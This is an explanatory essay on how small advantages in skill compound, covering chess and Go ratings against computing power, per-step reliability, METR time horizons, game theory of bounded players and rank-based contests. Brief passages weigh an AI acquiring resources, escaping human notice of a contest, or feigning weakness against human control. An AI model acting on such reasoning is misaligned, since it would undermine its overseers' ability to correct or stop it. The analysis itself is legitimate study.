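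How long that advantage lasts depends on other people. Two companies found weaknesses separately, so neither could count on being the only one to know. Anthropic and OpenAI also warn that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing research. They told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and brought forward the replacement of their own cryptography from several years away to the first half of 2027. The new standards rely on different mathematics that the discoveries don't affect, but their security is also unproven. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison (2026) quoted in July, thought there could be no better time for AI to become good at finding such weaknesses, because the world was already choosing replacements. If capable AI systems try to break the new problems and fail, that will be better evidence that the problems are hard than human experts alone could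 provide.

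## How small differences in skill add up over many steps

A better solver may have only a slight advantage on any one problem, but that advantage can add up over the dozens of moves in a chess game or the thousands of steps a research project may take. This is easiest to measure in board games, because they have an agreed scale of strength and decades of results.

### What computing power bought in chess and Go

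*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) uses the ratings and hardware of chess programs from 1957 to 2019. The programs gained about 38 Elo points a year, while the computing power they used grew by 38% a year. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 242 points. In Go, where usable records start in 1990, the gain was 246 points. Each further gain of about 240 points therefore needed ten times as much computing power as the one before. This pattern is behind Felten's prediction of slow growth.

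These are correlations, and programmers were improving their algorithms over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues answer that engineers in these fields have tested the effect of extra computing power directly. The team behind Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov, expected a tenfold increase in speed to add 200 points. Computing power accounts for 49% of the variation in strength in Go, compared with 88% in chess.

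In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 neural networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved versions of the networks played one another in about 700 million games. For networks between random and perfect play, each tenfold increase in training computation added about 500 Elo points. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) found the same logarithmic pattern in Connect Four and Pentago.

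They also point out that if a rating rises with the logarithm of computing power, playing strength follows a power law, where the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds of winning. In chess, at 242 Elo points per tenfold increase in computing power, a player's odds against a fixed opponent grow as computing power to the power 0.6. In Hex, at 500 points, the exponent is 1.25. Doubling the computing power therefore turns an even match into odds of about 1.5 to 1 in chess and 2.4 to 1 in Hex. The odds grew less than proportionally with computing power in chess and more than proportionally in Hex, although both records look like straight lines when Elo is plotted against the logarithm of computing power.

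Jones compares the Hex result to a game in which each player draws as many random numbers as it has units of computing power, and the highest number wins. A player with twice as many draws as its opponent wins two-thirds of the time. Perhaps each Hex player has a pool of strategies proportional to its computing power and whoever finds the better one wins, though Jones accepts that the resemblance may be a coincidence. On every board he used, the best networks matched a program that plays perfectly, and after that, more computing power brought no improvement.

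The same logarithmic pattern can matter much less outside a contest. A chess program with ten times its rival's computing power would score 80% against it. In weather forecasting, Thompson and colleagues found that a tenfold increase in computing power reduced the error in three-day temperature forecasts by a third of a degree Fahrenheit, which someone choosing a coat would hardly notice.

### From one game to a match

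Playing more games makes the stronger player's overall victory more likely. In *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Branwen gives the example of a player with an expected score of 94% per game. If we treat that as the chance p of winning each game and write q for 1 − p, the chance of winning a best-of-five match is

p³(1 + 3q + 6q²)

The three terms are the probabilities of winning the match in three, four and five games. If the stronger player has a 94% chance of winning each game (p = 0.94), their chance of winning the match is 99.8%. The weaker player's chances fall from about one in 17 in a single game to one in 500 in the match. In past chess results, a 94% chance of winning each game corresponds to having about a hundred times as much computing power as the opponent.

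| Computing power compared with rival | Elo advantage | Expected score in one game | Wins best of 5 | Wins best of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 10 | 51.4% | 53% | 61% |
| 2 times | 73 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 10 times | 242 | 80% | 94% | almost 100% |
| 100 times | 484 | 94% | 99.8% | almost 100% |

A player with 10% more computing power would need a match of about 10,000 games to be as likely to win it as Branwen's player is to win a match of five. A trading firm may well make that many bets, but no country fights that many wars. The calculation also assumes that the games are independent, but a weaker player could learn from each defeat and catch up during the match, or find a reliable trick and keep using it.

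For a given expected score, a stronger player who draws games instead of losing them is more likely to win a match, but draws also limit how high the score can go. An expected score of 94% might mean 94 wins and six losses in a hundred games, or 88 wins and 12 draws. In the second case, the stronger player fails to win a five-game match only if all five games are drawn, and the chance of that is about one in 40,000. But if a weaker player can draw 90% of games, no opponent can score more than 55% against them, however intelligent it is. Most experts believe that perfect chess ends in a draw, and the strongest engines draw so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers start them from unbalanced positions instead. A player who wins 10% of games and loses none would still win a 50-game match 99.5% of the time. The limit therefore matters a great deal if the prize is divided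 according to the score, but very little if the match winner takes it all.

Rating comparisons between chess engines and people are less certain than they appear. In July 2021 the engine Stockfish was rated 3,547, which was 665 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak, the highest any person had reached. By the rating formula, Carlsen would score about 2% against it. But modern engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines, not against people. Thompson and colleagues' history of chess programs uses games against people up to 2006 and games between computers after that. An error in joining the two scales would change the 665-point gap, though hardly anyone doubts that Stockfish would win.

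### When every step has to succeed

A chess player can lose a game and still win the match, but a single mistake can ruin a long calculation or a computer program. If each step succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of completing n steps is p^n. Setting this equal to one half gives the length of task that a solver finishes half the time:

n = ln(0.5) / ln(p)

| Success rate per step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 500 steps |
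|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 35% | almost 0 |
| 99% | 69 | 90% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 99% | 61% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 99.9% | 95% |

Raising a solver's per-step success rate from 99% to 99.9% is an improvement of less than 1%, but it lets the solver complete tasks ten times as long at the same overall success rate. The gain in length is proportional to the drop in errors, which are a tenth as frequent, though it looks far out of proportion to the rise in success rate. How much a customer would notice the difference depends on the task's length. The two solvers are nearly interchangeable on ten-step tasks, but the better one succeeds about 92 times as often on 500-step tasks.

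*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to argue that tests made up of short questions can make AI progress look slower than it is. The researchers then tested whether real language models follow the formula. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn they named one or more of the words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. The instructions included all the facts and the whole plan, so a model could fail only by not carrying out the steps correctly.

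All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when they had to answer without writing out any reasoning, even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models, with 32 billion parameters, was less than 50% likely to still be correct after 15 turns. Larger models stayed correct for much longer than smaller ones, even though the task required no extra knowledge.

The model's accuracy must have fallen as the task went on, because its first step was near-perfect and a constant accuracy of only 95.5% per turn would be enough to get 15 turns right half the time. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the record of the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. The more errors the record contained, the more often the model erred at turn 100. The researchers call this self-conditioning and suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation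 of a text will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes. Even with a perfect record, smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at the start. Models with more than 200 billion parameters largely avoided this decline, but they still showed self-conditioning.

Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were equally accurate at turn 100 whether the record of earlier turns was all correct or all wrong. This may be because the training rewarded right answers instead of likely continuations, or because the models no longer saw their earlier reasoning and worked out each turn afresh. Simpler ways to limit the effect of earlier errors had mixed results. Hiding all but the most recent turns helped, but asking models to check their own totals sometimes filled their context window, and taking the majority answer from several attempts helped only slightly.

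In a final test, the models received all the words at once. Without written reasoning, none of them could reliably add up more than six numbers. The next table shows the longest list that each reasoning model could add up at least 80% of the time, and the error rate this would imply if every step were equally reliable.

| Model | Steps completed 80% of the time | Implied success rate per step | Implied steps per error |
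|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% | 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 99.948% | 1,940 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% | 1,720 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% | 540 |

All four models date from 2025, and their developers have since replaced them. A one-step test could not have distinguished them, yet GPT-5 handled a list 18 times as long as Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Tools could easily erase this advantage, since a pocket calculator adds 2,176 numbers without error, and all the models would probably finish if they could write and run a short program. The gap would matter for long tasks that no reliable tool can do.

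### METR's time horizons

The research organisation METR measures something similar on more realistic work, mostly software tasks. It defines a task's length as the time human experts need to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the model will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to the time a human expert would need, and the model usually finishes much faster.

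Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a simple model fitted METR's early results. The model assumes that an AI has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with length measured by how long the task takes a human. Doubling the length then squares the chance of success, so an AI that succeeds at half of one-day tasks would succeed at a quarter of two-day tasks. For the AI to succeed 99% of the time, tasks could be only about a seventieth as long as those it completes half the time.

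In February 2026, another researcher's reanalysis persuaded Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, that the failure rate isn't constant. The new model adds a number k, which determines how the failure rate changes during a task. If h is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

0.5^((t/h)^k)

Setting k to 1 gives the constant-rate model. When k is below 1, an AI becomes less likely to fail in the next minute once it has got through the early part of a task. Estimates of k were about 0.6 for AI systems and 0.37 for people.

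| k | Length for 80% success | Length for 99% success | Chance of success at four times the 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (constant failure rate) | h / 3.1 | h / 69 | 6% |
| 0.6 (AI systems) | h / 6.6 | h / 1,160 | 20% |
| 0.37 (people) | h / 21 | h / 93,000 | 31% |

METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), reported 80% horizons that were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, which falls between the first two rows. But the formula can't be right about very short tasks. People in METR's tests had a 50% horizon of about an hour and a half, and the formula implies they would be 99% reliable only on tasks shorter than a tenth of a second. Ord considers 99% horizons deeply uncertain, because METR's curve fits about equally well and gives figures 20 times as long. Much useful work needs 99% reliability, so we can't tell from these data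 how much more of it a slightly better AI could do.

Time horizons have grown quickly. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists about 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025. Its successor, released two and a half months later, reached about 12 hours, according to Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). But the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the model could already do nearly everything in METR's tests. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used much longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continued exponential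 progress on some capabilities but weaker results where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the tests useful.

Doubling the horizon also doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that going from three-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Horizons may also be shorter for work inside companies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results are 33 times as long as those OpenAI measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If both rivals' horizons shrink by the same factor, the ratio between them stays the same, but fewer real projects are short enough for either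 to finish.

### When errors are correlated or can be corrected

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the falling failure rate in METR's curves can't show that AI systems settle into a task or learn to recover from mistakes. The average failure rate would fall even if every task had a constant failure rate, as long as some tasks were harder per minute than others. The AI would fail most of the hard tasks early, so the surviving attempts would mostly be on easier tasks.

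At the same average success rate per step, an AI completes more long tasks if its errors cluster in some tasks than if they are spread evenly over all of them. An AI that succeeds on 99% of steps in every task has a 37% chance of completing a 100-step task. If it instead never fails on half of the tasks and succeeds on 98% of steps in the other half, its average is still 99%, but it completes 57% of the tasks.

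However, retrying helps less when failures cluster on the same tasks. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, six attempts would produce at least one success 98% of the time. With METR's pattern, and even odds on the mixed tasks, six attempts would produce a success on only about 66% of tasks. Running more copies of the same AI would not help with the third that it always fails, so a different AI that could do those tasks would have an advantage that extra attempts could not match.

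The steps may also affect one another. In four experiments with two openly available reasoning models, Zhao asked for either a certain number of steps or twice as many. In every experiment, asking for more steps lowered accuracy on the steps that both versions shared. About half or more of the effect seemed to come from the longer lists in the instructions. If this happens in ordinary work too, multiplying success rates measured on short tasks will overestimate performance on long ones.

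Correcting errors can offset a difference in skill. Suppose an AI makes an error on 1% of steps, but a checker catches 90% of the errors and the AI redoes those steps. The effective error rate falls to about 0.1%, and the AI can finish a task of about 690 steps half the time, up from 69 steps without the checker. It does almost as well as an AI that makes a tenth as many mistakes.

Checking also narrows the gap between rivals on a task of fixed length. Without it, an AI with a 1% error rate per step completes 37% of 100-step tasks and one with a 2% error rate completes 13%, so the first succeeds almost three times as often. With the same checker, they complete 90% and 82%. Small differences in reliability therefore give the largest advantage where nobody can spot a mistake until the end, or where a mistake cannot be undone.

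### Skill against extra pieces

Extra resources can also make up for a lack of skill. Chess players have long evened up games by removing some of the stronger side's pieces at the start, which shows roughly how much material offsets a gap in skill. In 2016 the engine Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the strongest players in the world. It gave up a pawn in two games and a rook for a knight in the third, and gave Nakamura several free opening moves in the fourth. It drew the first three and won the last. In 2020 Komodo played six games against the grandmaster David Smerdon, starting each without a knight, and lost 5–1. A pawn was roughly a fair handicap against an elite player, but a knight was far too much even against a weaker grandmaster.

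Ordinary engines are poorly suited to these games, though, because they assume the opponent will reply as well as they would. An engine that is a knight down may then trade pieces because it rates every alternative as equally lost, and trades make the opponent's extra knight easier to use. Volunteers have since trained versions of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, specifically to play with a handicap, and these keep the position complicated until the opponent makes a mistake. In fast games, Leela can beat grandmasters when it starts without a knight, and many club players when it starts without its queen. So the exchange rate depends on how well the engine exploits its opponent's weaknesses, as well as on how strong it is against perfect replies. It also depends on the time limit, because people make fewer mistakes when they have more time.

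In 2023 the blogger titotal, playing as an amateur, took on Stockfish with pieces removed from the engine's side to find out when "brains beat brawn". The engine won when the handicap was small and lost when it was large enough. Superhuman skill therefore doesn't guarantee victory from every starting position, which suggests that an AI with few resources could lose to people who control almost everything.

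How far this carries over depends on the rules. A chess engine can't recruit its opponent's pieces or buy new ones, whereas an AI in the world might start with few resources and acquire more. People also have options that a chess player lacks, such as switching the machine off or refusing to deal with it. In chess, both sides see the whole board and know they are in a contest, whereas people might not realize that they are in one with an AI.

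Between two AI developers, the nearest equivalent to extra pieces is probably extra computing power. Judging by the historical record in chess, a rival could make up for software that is 100 Elo points weaker with about 2.6 times as much computing power, but making up for 484 points would take a hundred times as much. More thinking time can also make up for less training. Jones found that a Hex network trained with a tenth of the computation could play equally well if it used about 15 times as much during the game. A richer rival can therefore buy enough computing power to cancel out a small lead in skill fairly cheaply, but the amount needed grows so quickly that no one could afford to cancel out a large one.

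## What game theory proves about out-thinking an opponent

A better chess program wins because neither side can work out perfect play. In some simpler games, a player can protect itself completely against a far cleverer opponent. In matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal it. One player wins a point from the other if the coins match and loses a point if they differ. A player who chooses by flipping a fair coin breaks even on average against anyone, even an opponent who knows the plan, because nobody can predict how the next flip will land.

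Matching pennies is zero-sum: whatever one player wins, the other loses. In his minimax theorem of 1928, John von Neumann proved that every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many strategies has a value. One player has a strategy, possibly a random one, that guarantees winning at least this amount on average, and the other has a strategy that guarantees losing no more than that on average. The value of matching pennies is zero.

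The coin-flipper is protected against cleverer opponents but also only breaks even against someone who plays heads every time. To profit from a predictable opponent, a player has to stop choosing evenly, which a cleverer opponent could then exploit.

Chess has a safe strategy too, and it needs no coin flips because both players see the whole board. If perfect play leads to a draw, a player who followed this strategy would never lose. But nobody can compute it, so players rely on judgement and search, and the better player usually wins. The minimax theorem's guarantee therefore helps only players who can find the safe strategy and carry it out.

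Even in matching pennies, a player needs one random bit per round to play safely, as Budinich and Fortnow (2018) proved in *Repeated Matching Pennies with Limited Randomness*. If the player has only enough bits for 90% of the rounds, an opponent who knows its method can win at least 0.1 points a round on average. The opponent lists every sequence of moves that those bits could produce, guesses the move that most of them make next, and crosses off those that the player's actual move rules out. In a 100-round game, the list would start with 2^90 sequences, or about a billion billion billion.

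If neither player can do calculations on this scale, a few random bits may be enough to keep a player's moves unpredictable. A program can stretch the bits into a long sequence that no efficient method can predict, provided that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Cryptographers also assume, without proof, that these "one-way functions" exist. A rival that broke the program could predict the moves, but it would gain nothing against a player who flipped a real coin every round.

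### Strategies as machines

To study games in which both players are limited, game theorists need a measure of how complex a strategy is. One measure is the number of states in the smallest finite automaton that can carry it out. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of internal states. Each state determines a move, and the current state and the opponent's move together determine the next state. The strategy "play heads until the opponent plays tails, then play tails for ever" needs two states. Repeating a fixed sequence of n moves needs at most n states.

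Ben-Porath (1993), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, considered a zero-sum game repeated forever between two finite automata, one with n states and the other with m. The players may choose their automata at random, but the automata can't randomize during play. If m grows more slowly than any exponential function of n, the larger automaton's advantage disappears as n increases, and the average payoff approaches the value of a single round. This holds when m is any polynomial in n, even n^100.

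If m is large enough, however, the larger machine can limit the smaller one to the average payoff it could guarantee itself by playing the same move every time. In matching pennies, a player who always makes the same move can lose every round, so the smaller machine's average payoff falls from zero to −1.

To illustrate the first result, suppose a player flips a coin 1,000 times before the game and builds a machine with 1,000 states that repeats the results forever. The opponent has a machine with a million states. After one pass through the sequence, the opponent's machine can carry forward only which of its million states it is in, which is about 20 bits of information about 1,000 flips.

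From any one starting state, the larger machine is guessing at fair coin flips. The chance that it gets at least 60% of a pass right is no more than e^(−20), or about two in a billion. With a million starting states, the chance that any of them leads to such a good result is still at most 0.2%. In general, the chance that some starting state gets a share of at least 1/2 + ε right is at most

m · e^(−2ε²n)

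For any fixed ε, this shrinks to nothing as n grows unless m grows exponentially.

The larger machine can win almost every round by containing a separate plan for beating each possible opponent. It starts with the plan for the first opponent. Whenever it loses a round, it switches to the plan for the next opponent on the list that fits all the play so far. Eventually it reaches the right plan and never loses again. There are n^(2n+1) · 2^n machines with n states, counting every choice of starting state, moves and connections between states. Each plan takes n states, so the larger machine needs about n^(2n+2) · 2^n states.

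### How much larger the winning machine must be

Later work greatly reduced this number. Neyman's 1997 survey, *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata*, showed that the larger machine can guess sequences of moves instead of whole machines. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) found exactly where near-perfect prediction begins. In matching pennies, a machine with 2.001^n states can predict an n-state opponent almost perfectly when n is large. With 1.999^n states it falls slightly short but still wins nearly every round, so the advantage does not jump suddenly at 2^n. Nobody had worked out how the advantage grows at smaller exponential sizes.

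Makarov (2020), in *Playing odds and evens with finite automata*, looked for a single machine that beats every n-state opponent in all but finitely many rounds of odds and evens (also called matching pennies). Makarov proved that such a machine needs about 2^n states and that 2^n times some polynomial is enough.

The lower bound comes from counting the patterns an opponent can repeat. An opponent with ten states can repeat any of 99 ten-move patterns, counting rotations as one pattern and excluding those that just repeat a shorter pattern. To keep winning against one of these, a machine needs a loop of at least ten states that produces the same pattern. Loops for different patterns can't share states, so the machine needs at least 990 states, close to 2^10.

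Makarov's machine is much smaller than Ben-Porath's because a player who intends to keep winning needs to know only how the opponent behaves after losing, and the machine doesn't have to learn anything else. For ten-state opponents, it needs fewer than a billion states, compared with about 10^25 for Ben-Porath's.

Makarov also considers players who already know something about the opponent.

| What the player knows about a ten-state opponent | States needed to win all but finitely many rounds |
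|---|---|
| The whole machine and its starting state | 10 are enough |
| Everything except the starting state | 100 are enough |
| Only the number of states | At least 990, and fewer than a billion are enough |

A player who knew the opponent's design, for example by stealing it, would therefore need no more states than the opponent has, instead of exponentially more. This supports the view that knowledge and access can matter more than ability, at least when the opponent is a fixed machine.

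### States are a poor measure of intelligence

An exponential advantage in states may require very little hardware. A computer with b bits of memory can be in 2^b different states, so 2^1,000 states take only 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes. The player with 1,000 states needs only about ten bits to keep track of its place in the sequence, but its design also includes the results of 1,000 coin flips, which the count of states leaves out. In total, the two players store about the same amount of information.

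A cheap laptop could therefore beat the thousand-state machine. If it knew the length of the sequence, it could record the first 1,000 moves and win every round after that. *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players* (Fortnow and Whang, 1994) proves a much more general result. One efficient program beats every deterministic finite automaton at matching pennies after a number of rounds polynomial in the automaton's size, even without knowing that size in advance. The program repeatedly plays a test sequence, uses the replies to work out which state the opponent is in, and gradually extends a run of winning moves from there.

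With unlimited computing power, a player could learn even faster. There are about 10^24 possible ten-state machines. If the player always guessed what most of the remaining machines would do next, every wrong guess would eliminate at least half of them. The player could therefore make at most 79 wrong guesses, however long the game lasted.

Ben-Porath's theorem shows that a long random sequence is a good defence against an opponent with very little memory. It doesn't show that a player needs to be exponentially more intelligent to win. Ben-Porath's 1991 working paper of the same title separates the complexity of a strategy from the complexity of choosing it and deals only with the first, although much of what we call intelligence goes into choosing.

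Safe play needs little memory, even against an opponent with unlimited memory. Neyman and Okada (2009), in *Growth of strategy sets, entropy, and nonstationary bounded recall*, studied players who can choose their strategy at random but remember only the most recent rounds. Such a player can secure the value of the game against an opponent who remembers everything if the number of rounds it remembers grows as a large enough multiple of the logarithm of the number played. Between the thousandth round and the millionth, its memory need only double. If the multiple is too small, the opponent can hold the player to what it could secure by playing the same move every round.

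Outside zero-sum games, even a small machine can be hard to learn. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Fortnow and Whang describe an opponent that defects until the other player makes a secret sequence of moves, and then cooperates for as long as the other player defects. Under their payoffs, finding the sequence raises the player's earnings from at most one point a round to four. But if the opponent is a machine with 41 states, a player may need about a trillion rounds to find the sequence, and intelligence doesn't help because the player can only try possibilities, as with a combination lock.

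### Games in which computing power wins

The results so far ignore the time a player spends thinking. *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time* (Fortnow and Santhanam, 2009) reduces a player's payoff by a fraction δ for each step of computation, so after t steps the player keeps (1 − δ)^t of it. A player with a faster computer has a smaller δ, because each step takes less real time.

In the Largest Integer game, both players name a whole number and the larger number wins the entire pot. Ordinary game theory makes no prediction, because for any number a player names, a larger one would have been at least as good. When thinking reduces the payoff, the players can compete until the pot is worth nothing to either of them. But if one player's δ is smaller than the square of the other's, the faster player wins in some equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies where neither player can gain by changing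 only its own.

Suppose the slower player loses a millionth of its payoff per step and the faster one loses a ten-trillionth. If the faster player writes a number with a billion digits, it still keeps 99.99% of the prize. The slower player could write a longer number, but its prize would shrink to practically nothing before it finished. The faster player in this example is ten million times as fast, and Fortnow and Santhanam's result does not show that a player who is 10% faster would win the prize. If an equilibrium has to hold for any ratio of the players' speeds, both players end up with nothing.

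In Fortnow and Santhanam's Factoring game, a much faster player can still lose. Alice names a number and Bob tries to find its prime factors. If he succeeds, he gets 2 and she gets 1. If he fails, she gets 2 and he gets 1. Ordinary game theory predicts that Bob will win, because he could eventually factor any number. But if factoring is hard for typical numbers as well as for the worst ones, there is an equilibrium in which Alice wins, even if the number of steps Bob can take is the square or cube of the number she can. She chooses a number too long for him to factor, and he gives up at once. If somebody discovered an efficient way to factor, Bob would win in every equilibrium, provided he was fast enough.

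### Exploiting an opponent that learns

A player who tries to out-think an opponent usually relies on the opponent's past behaviour, and the opponent can exploit this. *On the Power of Deception in Repeated Games* (Ahmadi, Blum and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that respond to how often the other player has made each move. The main example is a learner that always chooses the move that would have earned it the most against all the other player's moves so far. The paper compares the most a player can earn by misleading such a learner with the most it can earn from a fixed strategy announced in advance, and calls the difference the deception bonus.

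One of their games is a variant of matching pennies in which the learner tries to match the deceiver's move but can also sit out a round for a tiny reward. The deceiver alternates between its two moves. Whenever the deceiver has played one move more often than the other, the learner plays that move, and loses a point when the deceiver plays the other. When the deceiver has played both equally often, the learner sits out. Over 1,000 rounds the deceiver wins 501 points, whereas the best announced strategy would earn it nothing on average.

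This is a disproportionate return, but it comes from knowing the learner's rule. A person who noticed the alternation could beat the deceiver every time. The learner could also have avoided any loss by sitting out every round, which requires no understanding of its opponent.

Some games offer no deception bonus, for instance when one move is always best for the learner. To find out what is typical, Ahmadi and colleagues ran 500 trials per setting on games with random payoffs between −1 and 1. The average bonus was much larger in zero-sum games than in games where the players' payoffs were independent, probably because games with independent payoffs often contain outcomes that suit both players. The bonus also grew roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, so a deceiver could keep gaining for as long as the learner kept the same rule.

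Even a simple learner can be hard to exploit fully. Ahmadi and colleagues proved that it is NP-hard to find a sequence of moves against such a learner that earns any fixed share of the best possible payoff, even in zero-sum games. But if the player exploiting the learner has only a few possible moves, a program can find the best sequence in time polynomial in the number of rounds.

### When the weaker player gains

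Gilboa and Samet (1989) proved in *Bounded Versus Unbounded Rationality* that, in a zero-sum game, an unlimited player can limit any finite automaton to the payoff the automaton could guarantee with a fixed move. They also found that in some other games the weaker player can "blackmail" the stronger one, which they called "the tyranny of the weak".

The stronger player's best strategy is to find out which machine the weaker player is using and play the best response to it. The weaker player can count on this and choose a machine that the stronger player does best by conceding to. Gilboa and Samet assume that the machine can get from any state to any other. Otherwise, the machine might forever punish the stronger player for a move made while finding out how it worked.

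The game of Chicken works the same way. Two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve, but a crash is the worst outcome for both. If one driver visibly can't turn the wheel, the other has to swerve. *I'd Rather Stay Stupid* (Seeman, 2013) gives a version in which two players each decide whether to factor a large number. The first figure in each cell is player 1's payoff.

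| | Player 2 factors | Player 2 doesn't factor |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 factors | 1, 1 | 1, 3 |
| Player 1 doesn't factor | 3, 1 | −10, −10 |

Suppose only player 2 has a quantum computer that can factor the number. Player 2 knows that player 1 can't factor it, so player 2 does and gets 1, while player 1 does nothing and gets 3. If player 1 acquires the same computer, two more equilibria become possible. In one, player 1 does the factoring. In the other, each player factors with probability 11/13, and about once in 42 games neither does and both lose 10. Player 1's average payoff is 1 in both of these, so player 1 might reasonably refuse the computer even if it were free.

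The old equilibrium is still possible after the upgrade, so player 1 might lose nothing. But in another of Seeman's examples, subsidizing one of a player's moves leaves only one equilibrium, and in it the player's payoff falls from 3 to 0. Without the subsidy, the opponent knew the player would never make that move, so it had to accommodate the player.

Seeman also proved that this can't happen in a two-player game whose payoffs always add up to the same total. If a change improves one player's payoff in every outcome of such a game, that player's equilibrium payoff can't fall. Weakness can help only when the players have some common interest, such as avoiding a crash. AI agents of unequal ability might have a common interest when they bargain.

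The opponent must also know about the weakness and believe in it, so a capable player can have a reason to pretend to be weaker than it is. It could also actually give up an option, for example by locking the quantum computer away while its opponent watches. Player 1's advantage therefore comes from being unable to back down, and a more intelligent player may be able to put itself in that position too.

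### Playing a different game

All of these theorems take the moves and payoffs as given, but real rivals, unlike chess players, can also act outside the rules. A more intelligent competitor might be better at finding ways to do so, while one with more money or legal authority might be able to set the rules. Most of the theorems also describe results over very many rounds, but an important contest may happen only once.

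The minimax theorem also guarantees a player only the value of the game, which may be bad for that player. Suppose the matcher has enough influence to change the rules of matching pennies, so that it wins three points when the coins agree and still loses one when they differ. The other player can still make its moves impossible to predict by flipping a coin, but it now loses an average of one point a round.

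## When rewards depend on rank

Two contests with the same prize can reward a small advantage very differently, depending on how much luck they involve. The economist Gordon Tullock published a formula for this in 1980, in a paper about competing for government favours. If two competitors put in efforts x and y, the first one's chance of winning is

x^r / (x^r + y^r)

The formula also works if x and y stand for ability. The higher the exponent r, the less luck matters and the more reliably the stronger side wins. The contest is a coin toss when r = 0 and a raffle when r = 1, where someone with 11 tickets beats someone with 10 about 52% of the time.

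| r | Chance of winning with a 10% advantage | Chance of winning with twice the ability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 52% | 67% |
| 2 | 55% | 80% |
| 10 | 72% | 99.9% |
| 50 | 99% | almost 100% |

The value of r depends largely on how accurately a contest measures the competitors. Suppose one AI answers 82% of questions correctly and another 80%, and their errors are independent. On a test of 100 questions, the better one scores higher about 64% of the time, counting a tie as half a win. On a test of 10,000 questions, it almost always does. If a buyer chooses whichever AI scores higher, the short test leaves the choice largely to chance, while the long test makes the contest close to winner-take-all.

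The exponents that link computing power to the odds of winning, about 0.6 in chess and 1.25 in Hex, are values of r for a single game. Luck matters less over a best-of-101 chess match, so the effective r is nearly 5 for a player with 10% more computing power.

Tullock's competitors also choose how much to spend on winning. Suppose the prize is worth $100 and one competitor gets 10% more effect from each dollar. At r = 1, each spends about $25 in equilibrium, which leaves average profits of $27 for the stronger and $23 for the weaker. At r = 1.5, each spends about $37, which leaves $16 and $9. The stronger competitor's profit advantage over its rival rises from 21% to 78%, but its own profit falls because both spend more on winning.

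### Superstars and tournaments

Sherwin Rosen's *The Economics of Superstars* (1981) explains why a few performers earn far more than others who are almost as talented. This happens when quantity can't make up for lower quality, as several mediocre concerts don't add up to one outstanding one, and when a performer can serve many more customers at little extra cost. If two singers each fill a room with 100 seats and the better one charges 10% more, she earns 10% more. If both can sell recordings, and she sells ten times as many at that higher price, she earns 11 times as much. Her talent has not changed, but customers who couldn't get a seat at her concert can now buy her recording instead of settling for the other singer.

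AI services only partly meet the condition about scale. A developer can serve every customer with copies of one model, but each answer uses computing power, so the developer's costs rise with the number of customers, unlike a broadcaster's. A developer without enough chips has to turn customers away or charge more, and some of them will go to the second-best AI.

For some tasks, several attempts by a cheap AI can replace one attempt by a better AI. If a computer can check a program or a proof, a customer can let the cheap AI try ten times and keep the attempt that works. This fails when the cheap AI makes the same mistake every time, or when nobody can recognise a good answer until it is too late. Superstar returns are more likely for tasks where repeated attempts fail in these ways, such as planning an expensive experiment, if customers can tell in advance which AI is better.

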